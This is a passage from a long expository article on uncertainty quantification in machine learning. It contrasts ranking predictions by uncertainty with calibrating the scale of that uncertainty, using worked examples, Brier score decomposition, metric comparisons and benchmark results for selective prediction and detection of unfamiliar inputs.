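# Ranking uncertainty or calibrating its scale, and which one a machine-learning decision needs

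## What it means to rank uncertainty and to get its scale right

In machine learning, uncertainty quantification means giving each prediction a number that expresses how far the prediction may be from the truth. The number can be a probability, a standard deviation or the width of an interval. People use it to decide which predictions to check by hand, how much money to set aside against errors, or which experiment to run next.

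Uncertainty estimates can be good in two ways. They can rank the inputs correctly, from the safest to the most doubtful. They can also have the right scale, so that answers with a stated 70% chance of being correct are correct about 70% of the time. A model's estimates can have either property without the other, and much of the disagreement over how to judge them is about which property a given decision needs.

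### The numbers a model attaches to its predictions

A classifier assigns a predictive probability to each of several categories, and the largest serves as its confidence. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) illustrates confident failure with two photographs. EfficientNet, an image classifier, mislabeled one as "typewriter keyboard" with 83.14% confidence and the other as "stone wall" with 87.63%. Neither mistake proves that the percentages are too high. Even if 87% is the correct confidence, about 13 in every 100 such answers will be wrong, and checking whether it is correct requires collecting many such answers.

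In regression, a model predicts a quantity, such as a temperature or a house price. It returns a best guess and a predictive standard deviation, which estimates the typical size of the error. The square of the standard deviation is the predictive variance. An interval expresses the same information as a range. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the range from 1.96 standard deviations below the guess to 1.96 above it should contain the truth 95% of the time. That 95% is the nominal level, and the share of true outcomes that fall inside the range is the interval coverage. Some methods produce only the interval. Wibbeke, Rohjans and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Quality of the Quantified Uncertainty for (Re)calibration*, point out that anyone can convert a normal distribution into an interval, but recovering the distribution from an interval requires knowing both the nominal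 level and the distribution's shape.

### Relative and absolute uncertainty

*NOMU* (Heiss, Weissteiner and colleagues, 2022), a paper on uncertainty estimates for neural networks, distinguishes "relative" from "absolute" uncertainty. In its Bayesian reasoning, if a modeller knew in advance how strongly the unknown function tends to vary, the uncertainty bounds would have the correct size and could be read in absolute terms. Usually nobody knows this, so the bounds show only how much more uncertain the model is at one input than at another, and a second step has to set their size. The paper describes these as two almost independent problems and addresses only relative uncertainty, using measures that do not change when every uncertainty is multiplied by the same factor. *CLEAR* (Azizi, Bodik and colleagues, 2025), a paper on intervals that weight two sources of uncertainty separately, adopts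 the same terms and gives "adaptive" and "calibrated" as their synonyms.

Sorting predictions by uncertainty requires only their order, while saying how much more uncertain one is than another requires a ratio. A strictly increasing function preserves the order of values and creates no ties, so applying one to the uncertainties can change every ratio without changing the ranking. Relative uncertainty in the ranking sense is the information that stays the same under any such function.

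The distinction is older than machine learning. Medical statisticians speak of calibration and discrimination, and weather forecasters of reliability and resolution. Discrimination is the ability of the stated values to separate cases that turn out one way from cases that turn out the other. Calibration is agreement between stated and observed values, and Chatterjee and Barber (2026), in *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration*, write it as a formula. If f(X) is the stated probability and Y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it does not, the model is calibrated when

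E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

If a diagnostic system's probabilities are calibrated, 70% of the patients to whom it assigns a 70% chance of disease have the disease. If a model's predicted standard deviations are calibrated, the average squared error is 9 among all inputs with a predicted standard deviation of 3.

The word "calibration" is ambiguous, because many authors use it both for the state of being calibrated and for the act of correcting a model's numbers. Wibbeke and colleagues call the state "calibration" and the correction "recalibration", which is done after training with held-out labelled data.

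Uncertainty can also be divided into aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from noise in the outcome, and epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data or knowledge. Hüllermeier and Waegeman contrast the toss of a coin with whether the Swahili word "kichwa" means head or tail. A person may be at fifty-fifty on both, but a dictionary settles the second. In *JUCAL*, Heiss, Lambrecht and colleagues (2026) use doctors who each feel too unsure to make a diagnosis to represent aleatoric uncertainty, and doctors who give confident but contradictory diagnoses to represent epistemic uncertainty. Estimates of either kind can be ranked correctly but have the wrong scale, or the reverse.

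### Four inputs and two models

A small example shows how far apart the two properties can be. Take four inputs that come up equally often. On each, the prediction error is normal with mean zero, and the true standard deviations are 1, 2, 3 and 4. Two models make identical predictions, and so identical errors, but differ in the uncertainty they attach:

- Model A gives half the true value each time: 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2.
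- Model B gives 2.74 for every input. The true variances are 1, 4, 9 and 16, their average is 7.5, and 2.74 is the square root of 7.5.

Suppose someone may keep only two of the four predictions. Model A ranks the inputs perfectly, so they would keep inputs 1 and 2, with a mean squared error of (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5. Model B gives all four inputs the same uncertainty, so they would have to pick at random. The mean squared error would then be 7.5 on average and 12.5 in the worst case, when the picks are inputs 3 and 4.

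Now suppose someone needs the average squared error over all four, which is 7.5. Model A's stated variances average 1.875, a quarter of that, while Model B's average exactly 7.5.

Model A's nominal 95% intervals are too narrow. They extend 1.96 × 0.5 = 0.98 true standard deviations to each side, so they contain a normal error only about 67% of the time at every input. Model B's intervals extend 5.37 to each side at every input and cover about 93.5% of errors on average, close to the nominal level. But their coverage falls from practically 100% at input 1 to 99.3% at input 2, 92.6% at input 3 and 82.0% at input 4.

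Doubling A's numbers repairs it completely, but no rescaling can repair B, because B's output is the same for all four inputs and so is any function of it. Stretching B's intervals to 5.83 on each side raises average coverage to 95%, but coverage for input 4 is still only about 85.5%, and the intervals are 11.7 wide, compared with an average of 9.8 for the doubled A.

Average (or marginal) coverage means that intervals contain the true value at the stated rate over the whole population of inputs, while conditional coverage means that they do so at each input or in each group. Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain why conditional coverage matters with the example of a patient who wants to know how reliable a test is in her case. The test's average reliability is less useful to her. Conditional coverage requires both a good estimate of how uncertainty varies and a correct scale, as Azizi and colleagues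 state in an appendix. Earlier in the same appendix, they match conditional coverage with relative uncertainty and average coverage with absolute uncertainty, but Model A has flawless relative uncertainty and still misses the 95% level at every input.

### Splitting the Brier score

For probabilities, Allan Murphy found in 1973 a way to read both properties off a single score. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, with 1 for an event that happens and 0 for one that does not. Lower is better. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, sets out Murphy's result, which in words is

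Brier score = reliability − resolution + outcome variance.

To compute the terms, group the N cases by stated probability. Let nₖ cases have the stated probability Pₖ, let ȳₖ be the share of those cases in which the event happened, and let ȳ be the share over all cases. Then

- reliability = Σ (nₖ/N) (ȳₖ − Pₖ)²
- resolution = Σ (nₖ/N) (ȳₖ − ȳ)²
- outcome variance = ȳ (1 − ȳ)

Despite its name, reliability here is a penalty, so zero is perfect. Murphy called the last term "uncertainty", but it depends only on how often the event happens, so no forecaster can change it.

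The split applies to uncertainty in a model's answers when the event being forecast is "this answer is correct". The stated probability is then the model's confidence, and resolution measures how well it separates trustworthy answers from doubtful ones. If the event is rain instead, forecasts of 10% and 90% are equally confident, and resolution measures how well the forecasts separate wet days from dry ones.

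Suppose a question-answering program gives 100 answers. It assigns 90% confidence to fifty of them, of which 35 are correct (70%), and 10% to the other fifty, of which 15 are correct (30%). Half of all answers are correct, so the outcome variance is 0.25. The stated confidence is off by 0.2 in both groups, so reliability is 0.2² = 0.04. Each group's accuracy also differs from the overall accuracy by 0.2, so resolution is 0.04 too. The Brier score is reliability minus resolution plus outcome variance, or 0.04 − 0.04 + 0.25 = 0.25.

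A second program gives the same answers and assigns 50% to each. Its reliability and resolution are both zero, and its Brier score is 0.25, the same as the first program's. The equal totals hide the fact that only the first program's score can be improved by correcting its probabilities. Replacing 90% with 70% and 10% with 30% lowers that score to 0.21, while the second program's probabilities are already calibrated.

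Murphy's derivation was long, but Siegert gets the same result from the scores of three sets of forecasts: the issued forecasts, their recalibrated versions, and a constant forecast at the overall rate. Reliability is the score of the issued forecasts minus that of the recalibrated ones (0.25 − 0.21 for the first program). Resolution is the score of the constant forecast minus that of the recalibrated ones (also 0.25 − 0.21). The sum works for any score because it only adds and subtracts the same quantities.

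Resolution also depends on the baseline. Siegert applied the split to forecasts of European summer temperatures for 1983 to 2009, using a score for continuous quantities. Resolution was 0.079 K when the baseline was the long-run distribution of temperatures. It fell to 0.043 K with a slightly more sophisticated baseline that used the previous summer's temperature.

Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can in principle always fix a forecast's reliability, but it cannot improve its resolution. *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) points out that reliable forecasts are easy to produce if they need not carry any information. The program that attaches 50% to everything produces forecasts of this kind, and so does Model B.

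### What each measure depends on

Researchers judge uncertainty estimates with a large stock of measures, and most of these depend on one property and are blind to the other.

| Measure | What it computes | Depends on order? | Depends on scale? | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | Probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one | Yes | No | Whether the percentages have the right size |
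| Spearman rank correlation | Agreement between the order of stated uncertainties and the order of squared errors | Yes | No | Whether the stated errors have the right size |
| Average interval coverage | Share of true outcomes inside the intervals | No | Yes | Which inputs the failures fall on |
| Mean interval width | Average distance from lower to upper end | No | Yes | Whether the truth is inside |
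| Expected calibration error (ECE) | Average gap between stated confidence and observed accuracy, over groups of similar confidence | No | Yes | Whether the model separates inputs at all |
| Expected normalised calibration error (ENCE) | The same idea for standard deviations: relative gap between stated and observed error in each group | No | Yes | Whether the model separates inputs at all |
| Brier score, log-likelihood, interval score, CRPS | See below | Yes | Yes | Which of the two properties is at fault |
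| Log-likelihood at the best single scale factor | See below | Yes, through ratios | No | The overall size |

The first program above has an AUROC of 0.70, counting ties as half, and recalibration doesn't change it. The program that assigns 50% to everything has an AUROC of 0.50, the value for random guessing. But the second program has the better ECE, a perfect 0 compared with 0.20 for the first.

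The "No" for ECE in the order column needs a qualification. A perfectly calibrated model cannot put two groups in the wrong order, because its predicted value for each group equals the observed rate. But it can give the same value to inputs with different true probabilities, and ECE does not penalize this.

ECE is also hard to measure. Most models return a slightly different probability for every input, and nobody can observe a frequency for a value that occurs once. Practitioners therefore group the values into bins, which can hide errors. Suppose a bin contains equal numbers of cases forecast at 60% and 80%, and the true rates are 80% and 60% respectively. The average forecast and average outcome are both 70%, so the binned error is zero, even though every forecast is off by 20 points and the forecasts rank the two groups in the wrong order. Chatterjee and Barber restate a theorem that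 no estimator avoids this problem entirely. They use the squared version of ECE, which for grouped forecasts equals Murphy's reliability term. If the model's outputs fill some interval around a value c, then for any estimator and any sample size there are data distributions on which the estimate is wrong, on average, by c(1 − c)/2 or nearly that much. For c = 0.5 that is 0.125, three times the reliability term of the first program. Their alternative sorts the cases by stated probability and multiplies the residuals of neighbours. On average, its estimate never exceeds the true squared ECE and is close to it unless the miscalibration changes erratically from one stated value to the next.

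A low rank correlation between predicted uncertainty and error does not by itself mean that the ranking is bad, because we observe only one error per input, and single errors are noisy. An input whose error has standard deviation 4 has a larger absolute error than one with standard deviation 3 only 59% of the time, so even a perfect ranking gets a modest correlation.

The scores that depend on both properties are mostly proper scoring rules, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. (Each also amounts to an average of losses over many possible decisions.) For a normal prediction with standard deviation s and error e, the negative log-likelihood, or NLL, is

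e²/(2s²) + ln s + ½ ln 2π.

The first term penalizes errors that are large relative to s, and the second penalizes a large s. The interval score for a 95% interval is its width plus forty times any distance by which the true value falls outside it. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the squared gap between the predicted cumulative distribution and a step function at the true outcome. It reduces to the absolute error when the prediction has no spread. Lower is better for all of these scores.

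Here are the expected values for the four inputs:

| | Model A | Model B | Model A, doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the two safest picks | 2.5 | 7.5 (random picks) | 2.5 |
| Average squared error implied by the model (truth: 7.5) | 1.875 | 7.5 | 7.5 |
| Average coverage of nominal 95% intervals | 67% | 93.5% | 95% |
| Mean interval width | 4.9 | 10.7 | 9.8 |
| ENCE | 1 | 0 | 0 |
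| Interval score | 22.2 | 15.0 | 11.7 |
| CRPS | 1.52 | 1.49 | 1.41 |
| NLL | 3.02 | 2.43 | 2.21 |
| NLL at the best single scale factor | 2.21 | 2.43 | 2.21 |

The model that cannot rank cases by uncertainty beats model A, which ranks them perfectly, on the interval score, CRPS and NLL. That result is fair for the uncertainties as they stand, but it is a poor guide to which model to keep, because multiplying A's uncertainties by one constant makes A the best of the three.

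Wibbeke and colleagues compared regression calibration measures on 26 datasets and found that they often contradict one another, so much that a researcher could pick a flattering one. They name ENCE as one of the two most dependable, which may well be right for checking whether a recalibration worked. But in the ENCE row, Model B gets a perfect score, the same as the doubled A, so ENCE alone cannot distinguish a useful model from a useless one. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026), a study of machine-learned models of atoms, avoids this problem by reporting ENCE for scale and Spearman correlation for order.

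Wibbeke and colleagues caution that most of these measures also depend on how accurate the predictions are. In the four-input example, models A and B make the same errors, so every difference in the table comes from the stated uncertainty. When two real models are compared, one may have a better CRPS only because its predictions are more accurate.

### Taking the scale out of the log-likelihood

The last row of the table uses a procedure from the *NOMU* paper. Heiss and colleagues wanted to compare methods whose raw outputs differed greatly in size. Deep ensembles, which measure uncertainty by the disagreement among several separately trained networks, typically needed a scaling factor about ten times larger than the other methods did to reach the same coverage. The researchers therefore multiplied each method's standard deviations by a single factor c, chose the c that gave the lowest NLL,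 and compared those lowest values.

A little algebra shows why this removes the scale. The best c² is the average of e²/s², and putting it back into the formula gives

lowest NLL = ½ + ½ ln(average of e²/s²) + average of ln s + ½ ln 2π.

Multiplying every s by ten lowers the second term by ln 10 and raises the third by ln 10, so the total doesn't change. The best scaling factor is 2 for Model A, which lowers its NLL from 3.02 to 2.21, and 1 for Model B, which leaves its NLL unchanged. The remaining difference of 0.22 between them is due to B's failure to tell the inputs apart.

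The result reflects relative uncertainty in the sense of ratios, which is stricter than order. Suppose a third model returns variances of 1, 4, 9 and 16 where it should return standard deviations. It still ranks the inputs perfectly, so it is as useful as Model A for picking the safest ones. But its lowest NLL is 2.49, slightly worse than that of Model B, which cannot tell safer inputs from riskier ones. A model that ranks perfectly can therefore score badly on this measure because its ratios are distorted, so someone who only needs the ranking should also use a rank measure.

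A similar method stretches every model's intervals to the same average coverage and then compares their widths, which gives the 9.8 against 11.7 found earlier. Azizi and colleagues warn against minimizing this width. The narrowest intervals that hold 95% of the time on average over the four inputs have a mean width of about 9.5, but they cover input 4 only 91% of the time and input 1 more than 98% of the time.

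### Three kinds of decision

People use these numbers in three broad ways. Some rank cases, either to send the most doubtful ones to an expert or to choose which examples to label next. Azizi and colleagues argue that relative uncertainty is often enough for this, and here Model A is as good as a perfect model. Others, such as insurers and climate forecasters, add up risk over a population and need the average to be the right size. Model A would leave an insurer with a quarter of the reserve it needs, while Model B would get the total right without identifying any risky cases. Others need coverage, meaning a range that contains the truth at its nominal rate. Whether a model is adequate then depends largely on whether that rate must hold on average or for each input. Model B nearly meets a 95% requirement on average, but at input 4, 18% of outcomes fall outside its range.

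## The case for ranking when choosing which predictions to trust

If a hospital has time to recheck only 50 of a model's 1,000 diagnoses, it needs to know which 50 are most likely to be wrong. The model's confidence percentages can all be inaccurate, as long as those 50 diagnoses have the lowest ones. This is the simplest argument for ranking predictions correctly first and fixing the scale afterward, which is a separate and easier problem.

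Fixing the scale is easier because it often requires only one number, the factor c by which to multiply every standard deviation. If the errors are normal and the model has the ratios between its standard deviations right, 50 held-out labelled cases are enough to estimate c with a standard error of about 10%, and 200 cases reduce that to about 5%. Learning which inputs are doubtful is harder because it requires estimating a function of the inputs. A better value of c doesn't help a model that has failed to learn that function, such as Model B.

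### Why raw uncertainty bounds are only relative

Heiss and colleagues built *NOMU* on this division of labour. The method is meant for neural networks that learn from few examples with almost no noise, so that nearly all the uncertainty is epistemic. It produces a prediction f̂(x) and an uncertainty σ̂(x), and places its bounds at

f̂(x) ± c σ̂(x).

The user has to set the calibration constant c afterwards, because the prior scale (how strongly the function tends to vary) is usually unknown. According to the paper, all other methods have the same limitation.

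The size of NOMU's uncertainty is arbitrary because of how the network is trained. One part of the network makes predictions and another outputs the uncertainty. The loss function penalizes uncertainty at the training points, where the value of a noiseless function is already known, and rewards it everywhere else. Regularization keeps the output smooth, so uncertainty rises gradually with distance from the data. How high it rises depends on weights that the user picks, and no term in the loss compares the uncertainty with the size of actual errors. The network does learn which differences between inputs count as distance. For a model that recognizes facial expressions, an unusual mouth should raise the uncertainty much more than an unusual background.

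To test the method, the researchers drew 200 random functions from a Bayesian neural network and gave each competing method its best scale factor c. In one dimension, with eight training points, NOMU's average NLL was −1.65, compared with −1.08 for a Gaussian process, −0.38 for deep ensembles, and −0.34 for Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of a single network. In five dimensions, NOMU was only slightly ahead of the Gaussian process, at −0.37 against −0.33. A wrong overall scale can't explain these gaps, though better predictions may explain part of them. On nine standard datasets with noisy outcomes, NOMU performed roughly as well as the other methods.

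### The scale of a Gaussian process

For a Gaussian process, one can prove that the prior scale does not affect the ranking. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Before seeing any data, the modeller specifies the covariance between the function's values at every pair of inputs, and the data then narrow the distribution.

Write the prior covariance as s²k₀(x, x′), where k₀ fixes the shape and s multiplies the prior standard deviation. Let K₀ be the matrix of k₀ between the training inputs, v the vector of k₀ between a new input x and the training inputs, and f the vector of observed values. Without noise, the posterior mean and variance at x are

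mean = (s²v)ᵀ (s²K₀)⁻¹ f = vᵀK₀⁻¹f

variance = s²k₀(x, x) − (s²v)ᵀ (s²K₀)⁻¹ (s²v) = s² [k₀(x, x) − vᵀK₀⁻¹v].

The factor s cancels in the posterior mean and multiplies every posterior variance by s². Doubling s therefore doubles every posterior standard deviation without changing any prediction or the ranking of predictions by uncertainty.

A common choice is k₀ = exp(−d²/2ℓ²), where d is the distance between two inputs and ℓ is a length the modeller sets. With a single training point, the posterior standard deviation is 0.47s at a distance of half ℓ from that point and 0.80s at a distance of ℓ. The second is 1.69 times the first whether s is 1 or 100.

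The observed values carry some information about s, but an estimate of s from eight points has a standard error of roughly 25%, even if the shape k₀ is exactly right.

The result no longer holds when measurements are noisy, because if the noise variance stays fixed, changing s changes how much weight the model gives each measurement. Suppose one input has been measured once. A second input, far from the first, has not been measured, but its squared correlation with a point measured ten times is 0.8. Without noise, their posterior variances are 0 and 0.2s², so the second is more uncertain. When the noise variance equals s², they are 0.50s² and 0.27s², so the first is more uncertain. The proof covers only the prior's overall scale, not its shape k₀. Using a different length scale for each feature changes which inputs count as far from the data.

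### Selective prediction and its curve

Selective prediction is the standard way to test a ranking. The model answers when its confidence reaches a threshold τ and abstains otherwise. Let g(x) be 1 for an accepted input and 0 for a rejected one. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the two quantities of interest:

acceptance rate = E[g(x)]

selective error = E[1{f(x) ≠ y} g(x)] / E[g(x)].

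The second is the selective error, which is the error rate among accepted answers. (Most papers call the acceptance rate "coverage", which is different from interval coverage.) Loosening the threshold τ traces a curve of selective error against acceptance rate. If the ranking is good, the curve starts low and rises to the model's ordinary error rate when every answer is accepted.

The area under the curve summarizes it in one number. With the N answers sorted from most to least confident, the area is the average of the error rates among the first answer, the first two, the first three, and so on up to all N.

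Suppose a model gives ten answers, ranked from most to least confident, and the sixth and tenth are wrong. As answers are accepted in that order, the error rate is zero for the first five, then 1/6, 1/7, 1/8, 1/9 and 2/10. The area under the risk-coverage curve is the average of these ten rates, 0.075. A perfect ranking would put the two wrong answers last and reduce the area to 0.031, while a random order averages 0.2.

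Even a perfect ranking doesn't bring the area down to zero, because the area also depends on how many mistakes the model makes. A more accurate model can therefore have a smaller area despite a worse ranking. *To Predict or Not to Predict?* (2026) describes a remedy from Vazhentsev and colleagues, which rescales the area by where it falls between the areas for a random and a perfect ranking. On that scale, the ranking in the example is 74% of the way from random to perfect.

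### Fixed review budgets

Suppose a person reviews the lowest-scoring 5% of predictions. Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the same 5% at the bottom, so the reviewer sees the same cases and finds the same mistakes. *Reading Calibrated Uncertainty from Language Model Trajectories* (2026) notes that the performance of threshold rules in general depends only on how well the score ranks inputs by likely correctness.

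A set of results in Fishkov, Kotelevskii and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Regression Using Proper Scoring Rules*, demonstrates this neatly. From the same predictive variance V, four scoring rules yield four uncertainty measures:

√(V/π), ½ ln(2πeV), −1/(2√(πV)) and V.

The four measures have different units, and the third is always negative, but all four rise with V. Each scored 0.327 on selective prediction and 0.777 on spotting unfamiliar inputs.

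When cases arrive one at a time, an operator can't sort them first, so the 5% rule needs a cutoff. The cutoff is the uncertainty score that 5% of recent cases exceeded, and finding it takes no labels. If the incoming cases get harder, the operator can recompute it from the latest scores. Top-k selection, such as picking the hundred most uncertain examples to label next, also needs only a ranking, and the order within the hundred doesn't matter.

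*Exploiting Uncertainties from Ensemble Learners to Improve Decision-Making in Healthcare AI* (Tan, Jin and colleagues, 2020) studies a budget of this kind for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease. A group of classifiers screens photographs of the retina. Doctors confirm the positives but normally don't check the negatives, so they don't catch the cases the classifiers miss. The paper proposes also sending doctors the most uncertain q% of negatives, and tests which of two scores finds more missed cases: how close the classifiers' average output is to the decision threshold, or how much their outputs vary.

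They assumed that the classifiers' outputs for each image follow a beta distribution, which lies between 0 and 1, and that its two parameters have the same sum for every image. Under that assumption, the variance rises with the mean throughout the negative half of the range. With infinitely many classifiers, ranking by either score would therefore select exactly the same images, even though the scores' values are very different. With only a few classifiers, chance variation puts some pairs of images in the wrong order, and the theoretical upper bound on these errors is lower for the mean. This favours the mean but doesn't prove that it always ranks images better. Experiments on retinal photographs also favoured the mean. Variance has a more obvious weakness when every classifier outputs 0.5, because the case is then about as ambiguous as possible, but the variance is zero and the image goes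 to the bottom of the review list.

The argument also requires all the scores to come from the same model. Two clinics might each have the four inputs from the earlier example, with true standard deviations of 1, 2, 3 and 4. The first clinic's model reports half of each value, and the second's reports them correctly. Both models rank their own clinic's cases perfectly. If the clinics share a reviewer who can check four of the eight cases, the reviewer should get the two 3s and the two 4s. Sorting by reported uncertainty instead sends three cases from the second clinic, including one with a true value of 2, and leaves out the 3 from the first.

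This happens in ordinary research when several versions of a model are tested on different parts of a dataset. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) warns that pooling predictions from five models, each recalibrated with its own constant, can noticeably change the area under the curve, so it bases its conclusions on the separate results. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) takes the same precaution and does not rank raw uncertainties across models. A shared budget therefore depends on scale to the extent that the models' scores must be comparable.

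### Does the best ranking for abstention also detect unfamiliar inputs?

Detecting unfamiliar inputs is another ranking task. The model should be more uncertain about a kind of image it has never seen than about the kinds it trained on. Researchers usually measure this by AUROC, which here is the probability that a randomly chosen unfamiliar input gets a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen familiar one. Choosing a threshold that flags, say, 1% of familiar inputs requires only an unlabeled sample of them.

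Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) used the benchmark in *probly*, a software package, to compare 23 methods on both tasks. On ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, every method used a ResNet50 network, and results were averaged over three runs. For abstention, they ranked photographs by total uncertainty and computed the area under the curve of accuracy against rejection rate, so higher is better. For unfamiliar inputs, they ranked by epistemic uncertainty. The "near" test used objects resembling the training categories, and the "far" test used textures and wildlife photographs.

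| Method (ImageNet) | Abstention: area | Near unfamiliar: AUROC | Far unfamiliar: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.927 | 0.777 | 0.779 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.935 | 0.783 | 0.820 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.930 | 0.800 | 0.828 |
| Credal relative likelihood | 0.927 | 0.806 | 0.827 |
| Laplace approximation | 0.916 | 0.785 | 0.821 |
| Bayesian neural network | 0.930 | 0.748 | 0.778 |

The deep ensemble did best at abstention, but credal methods, which represent uncertainty with a set of probability distributions, did best on both tests with unfamiliar inputs. The credal wrapper uses the same ten trained networks as the deep ensemble and differs only in how it combines their outputs. The Laplace approximation, which adds a spread of plausible weights around a trained network, did worse than a single network at abstention but much better on far inputs.

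The margins at abstention are small. The area is the average accuracy over all rejection rates, and the ensemble's is 0.8 percentage points higher than a single network's. Some of that lead may come from better classification instead of better ranking, since this area isn't rescaled.

The sharpest contrast between abstention and detecting unfamiliar inputs came from CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. SubEnsemble, a low-compute ensemble, slightly beat the single network at abstention, 0.994 to 0.993. At detecting unfamiliar inputs, its AUROC was 0.502 in the near test and 0.498 in the far test, about the same as random guessing.

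The benchmark by Hofman and colleagues shows that no method is always best, but it doesn't show which kind of uncertainty suits which task, because they used a different kind for each. Fishkov and colleagues tested total, aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty on both tasks. They trained ensembles of ten networks, each predicting a mean and a variance, and computed all three kinds of uncertainty under four scoring rules.

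The abstention test used seven sets of images with numerical targets, such as the number of dots, the angle of an arrow or the number of pixels showing cars in a street scene. The score is based on the curve of squared error as the share of predictions accepted varies from 50% to 100%, and lower is better. To test unfamiliar inputs, the researchers trained the networks to read four-digit numbers made of handwritten digits, then replaced one or all of the digits with other images.

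| Scoring rule | Abstention (lower is better): total / aleatoric / epistemic | Unfamiliar inputs (AUROC): total / aleatoric / epistemic |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS | 0.318 / 0.356 / 0.339 | 0.794 / 0.714 / 0.825 |
| Logarithmic | 0.323 / 0.356 / 0.397 | 0.802 / 0.713 / 0.827 |
| Squared error | 0.320 / 0.357 / 0.325 | 0.792 / 0.714 / 0.820 |
| Quadratic | 0.319 / 0.356 / 0.514 | 0.800 / 0.713 / 0.816 |

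Under every rule, total uncertainty worked best for deciding when to abstain, and epistemic uncertainty worked best for detecting unfamiliar inputs. This makes sense, since a prediction can be far off because the outcome is noisy or because the model has learned too little. Someone deciding whether to rely on a prediction cares about both, but including noise in the outcome makes unfamiliar inputs harder to recognize.

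The choice of scoring rule hardly affected the ranking by total uncertainty, but it could badly degrade the ranking by epistemic uncertainty, whose abstention score ranges from 0.325 to 0.514. Whether a ranking is right therefore depends on what it is for. This is not an argument for calibrating the scale, because neither task depends on it.

### A target error rate also needs a threshold

Often the requirement is a maximum error rate instead of a budget, such as answering as many cases as possible while getting no more than 5% of them wrong. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a benchmark on screening for retinal disease, reports results for glaucoma under both kinds of requirement. Using the model's largest class probability as confidence and accepting 90% of cases gave an error rate of 14.5%. Averaging predictions over altered copies of each image cut that to 10.8%. With averaging, the model could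 accept 60.8% of cases at a 5% error rate.

Both figures come from the same kind of curve, but they require different information. Accepting the best 90% of predictions requires only their order. Stopping at the 5% error mark requires knowing where that mark falls on the list, which the order alone doesn't determine. If every prediction became twice as likely to be wrong, the ranking would stay the same but the mark would move.

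Proponents of ranking reply that labelled cases are enough to set the threshold, without calibrated probabilities. A user can sort held-out cases by confidence, accept them from the most confident down, and stop before the error rate among accepted cases passes 5%. The score at that point is the threshold, whether it is 0.7 or 4,000.

*Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) shows that the same class of rules is optimal whether the user fixes the acceptance rate, caps the error rate or sets a fixed penalty for each abstention. These rules accept the inputs whose probability of error is below a cutoff. Any score that orders inputs by their probability of error therefore works equally well once the user adjusts the cutoff. With a fixed penalty, the cutoff on the probability of error equals the penalty, so applying it unadjusted to an uncalibrated score would put the cutoff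 in the wrong place.

*When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), a study of identifying molecules from mass spectra, uses an algorithm called SGR to allow for chance in the held-out sample. The user supplies a target error rate and a small probability δ of exceeding it, and SGR returns a threshold.

The reply is convincing when labels are plentiful and the future resembles the past, but it weakens quickly when labels are few. For a threshold fixed in advance, 59 accepted cases without a mistake are enough to be 95% confident that the true error rate is below 5%. With one mistake, the requirement rises to 93 cases. A 1% target requires 299 cases without a mistake, and trying several thresholds requires more. Only accepted cases count, so a stricter threshold requires more labelled cases overall. *SIEVES* (2026), a paper on abstention that scores visual evidence, argues that the acceptance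 rate at a chosen error rate can be more relevant to deployment than the area under the curve, but cautions that a few answers can change that rate on a small dataset.

Changes in the data are a bigger problem. Suppose a model accepts two equally common groups of cases, with error rates of 1% and 9%, for an average of 5%. Later the second group becomes three times as common as the first. The ranking is still perfect, but the error rate at the old threshold is now 7%, and no one can tell this from the scores. If the model had given the correct error probabilities of 1% and 9%, anyone could have averaged them over the accepted cases, found the 7% error rate, and accepted only a third of the second group to return to 5%, without any new labels.

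Correct scale is an advantage here only if the stated probabilities stay accurate after the change. Fisch, Jaakkola and Barzilay (2022), in *Calibrated Selective Classification*, note that models that are well calibrated on familiar data can be badly calibrated on data from elsewhere. If the error rate within each group had also risen, the stated 1% and 9% would have been as out of date as the threshold.

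Without labels, a ranking can still determine which predictions to review within a fixed budget, but it can't provide an error rate. The only way to get one is to assume the model's own probabilities are correct, with no way to check them.

Fisch and colleagues also question whether ranking by likely error is enough for the predictions a model releases. Their example is a patient with a 30% chance of developing lung cancer. "No cancer" is probably the right answer, so a selective classifier may well accept it, but a doctor who knew about the 30% might choose a very different care plan. A classifier that answers only the clear cases is also of limited help to radiologists, who most need help with the unclear ones.

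The researchers therefore trained a second model to reject inputs on which the first model's stated probability is unreliable. An input with a dependable 30% can stay, even though its outcome is uncertain. The aim is calibration among the accepted cases alone:

E[Y | f(X) = α, g(X) = 1] = α.

This approach reduced the area under the curve of calibration error against acceptance rate by 18–25% compared with the usual rules, such as rejecting the least confident predictions. The tests covered image classification and lung cancer risk, using data altered in ways the second model had not seen in training.

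## The case for correct scale when weighing costs and adding up risks

On this view, scale comes first when someone weighs a probability against a harm or adds probabilities up, because both use the numbers themselves. A doctor deciding on surgery has to compare a patient's risk with the harm of an unnecessary operation, and an insurer has to add up drivers' risks to know whether next year's premiums will cover next year's claims. Neither can do this with only a ranking from safest to riskiest. A ranking is enough for a reviewer with time for 50 cases, who only has to compare predictions with one another.

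### Comparing a risk with a price

Suppose that treating a healthy patient (a false positive) costs C_FP, leaving a sick one untreated (a false negative) costs C_FN, and correct decisions cost nothing. If the patient has the disease with probability p, treatment costs (1 − p)C_FP on average and withholding it costs pC_FN. Treatment is the cheaper choice when

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

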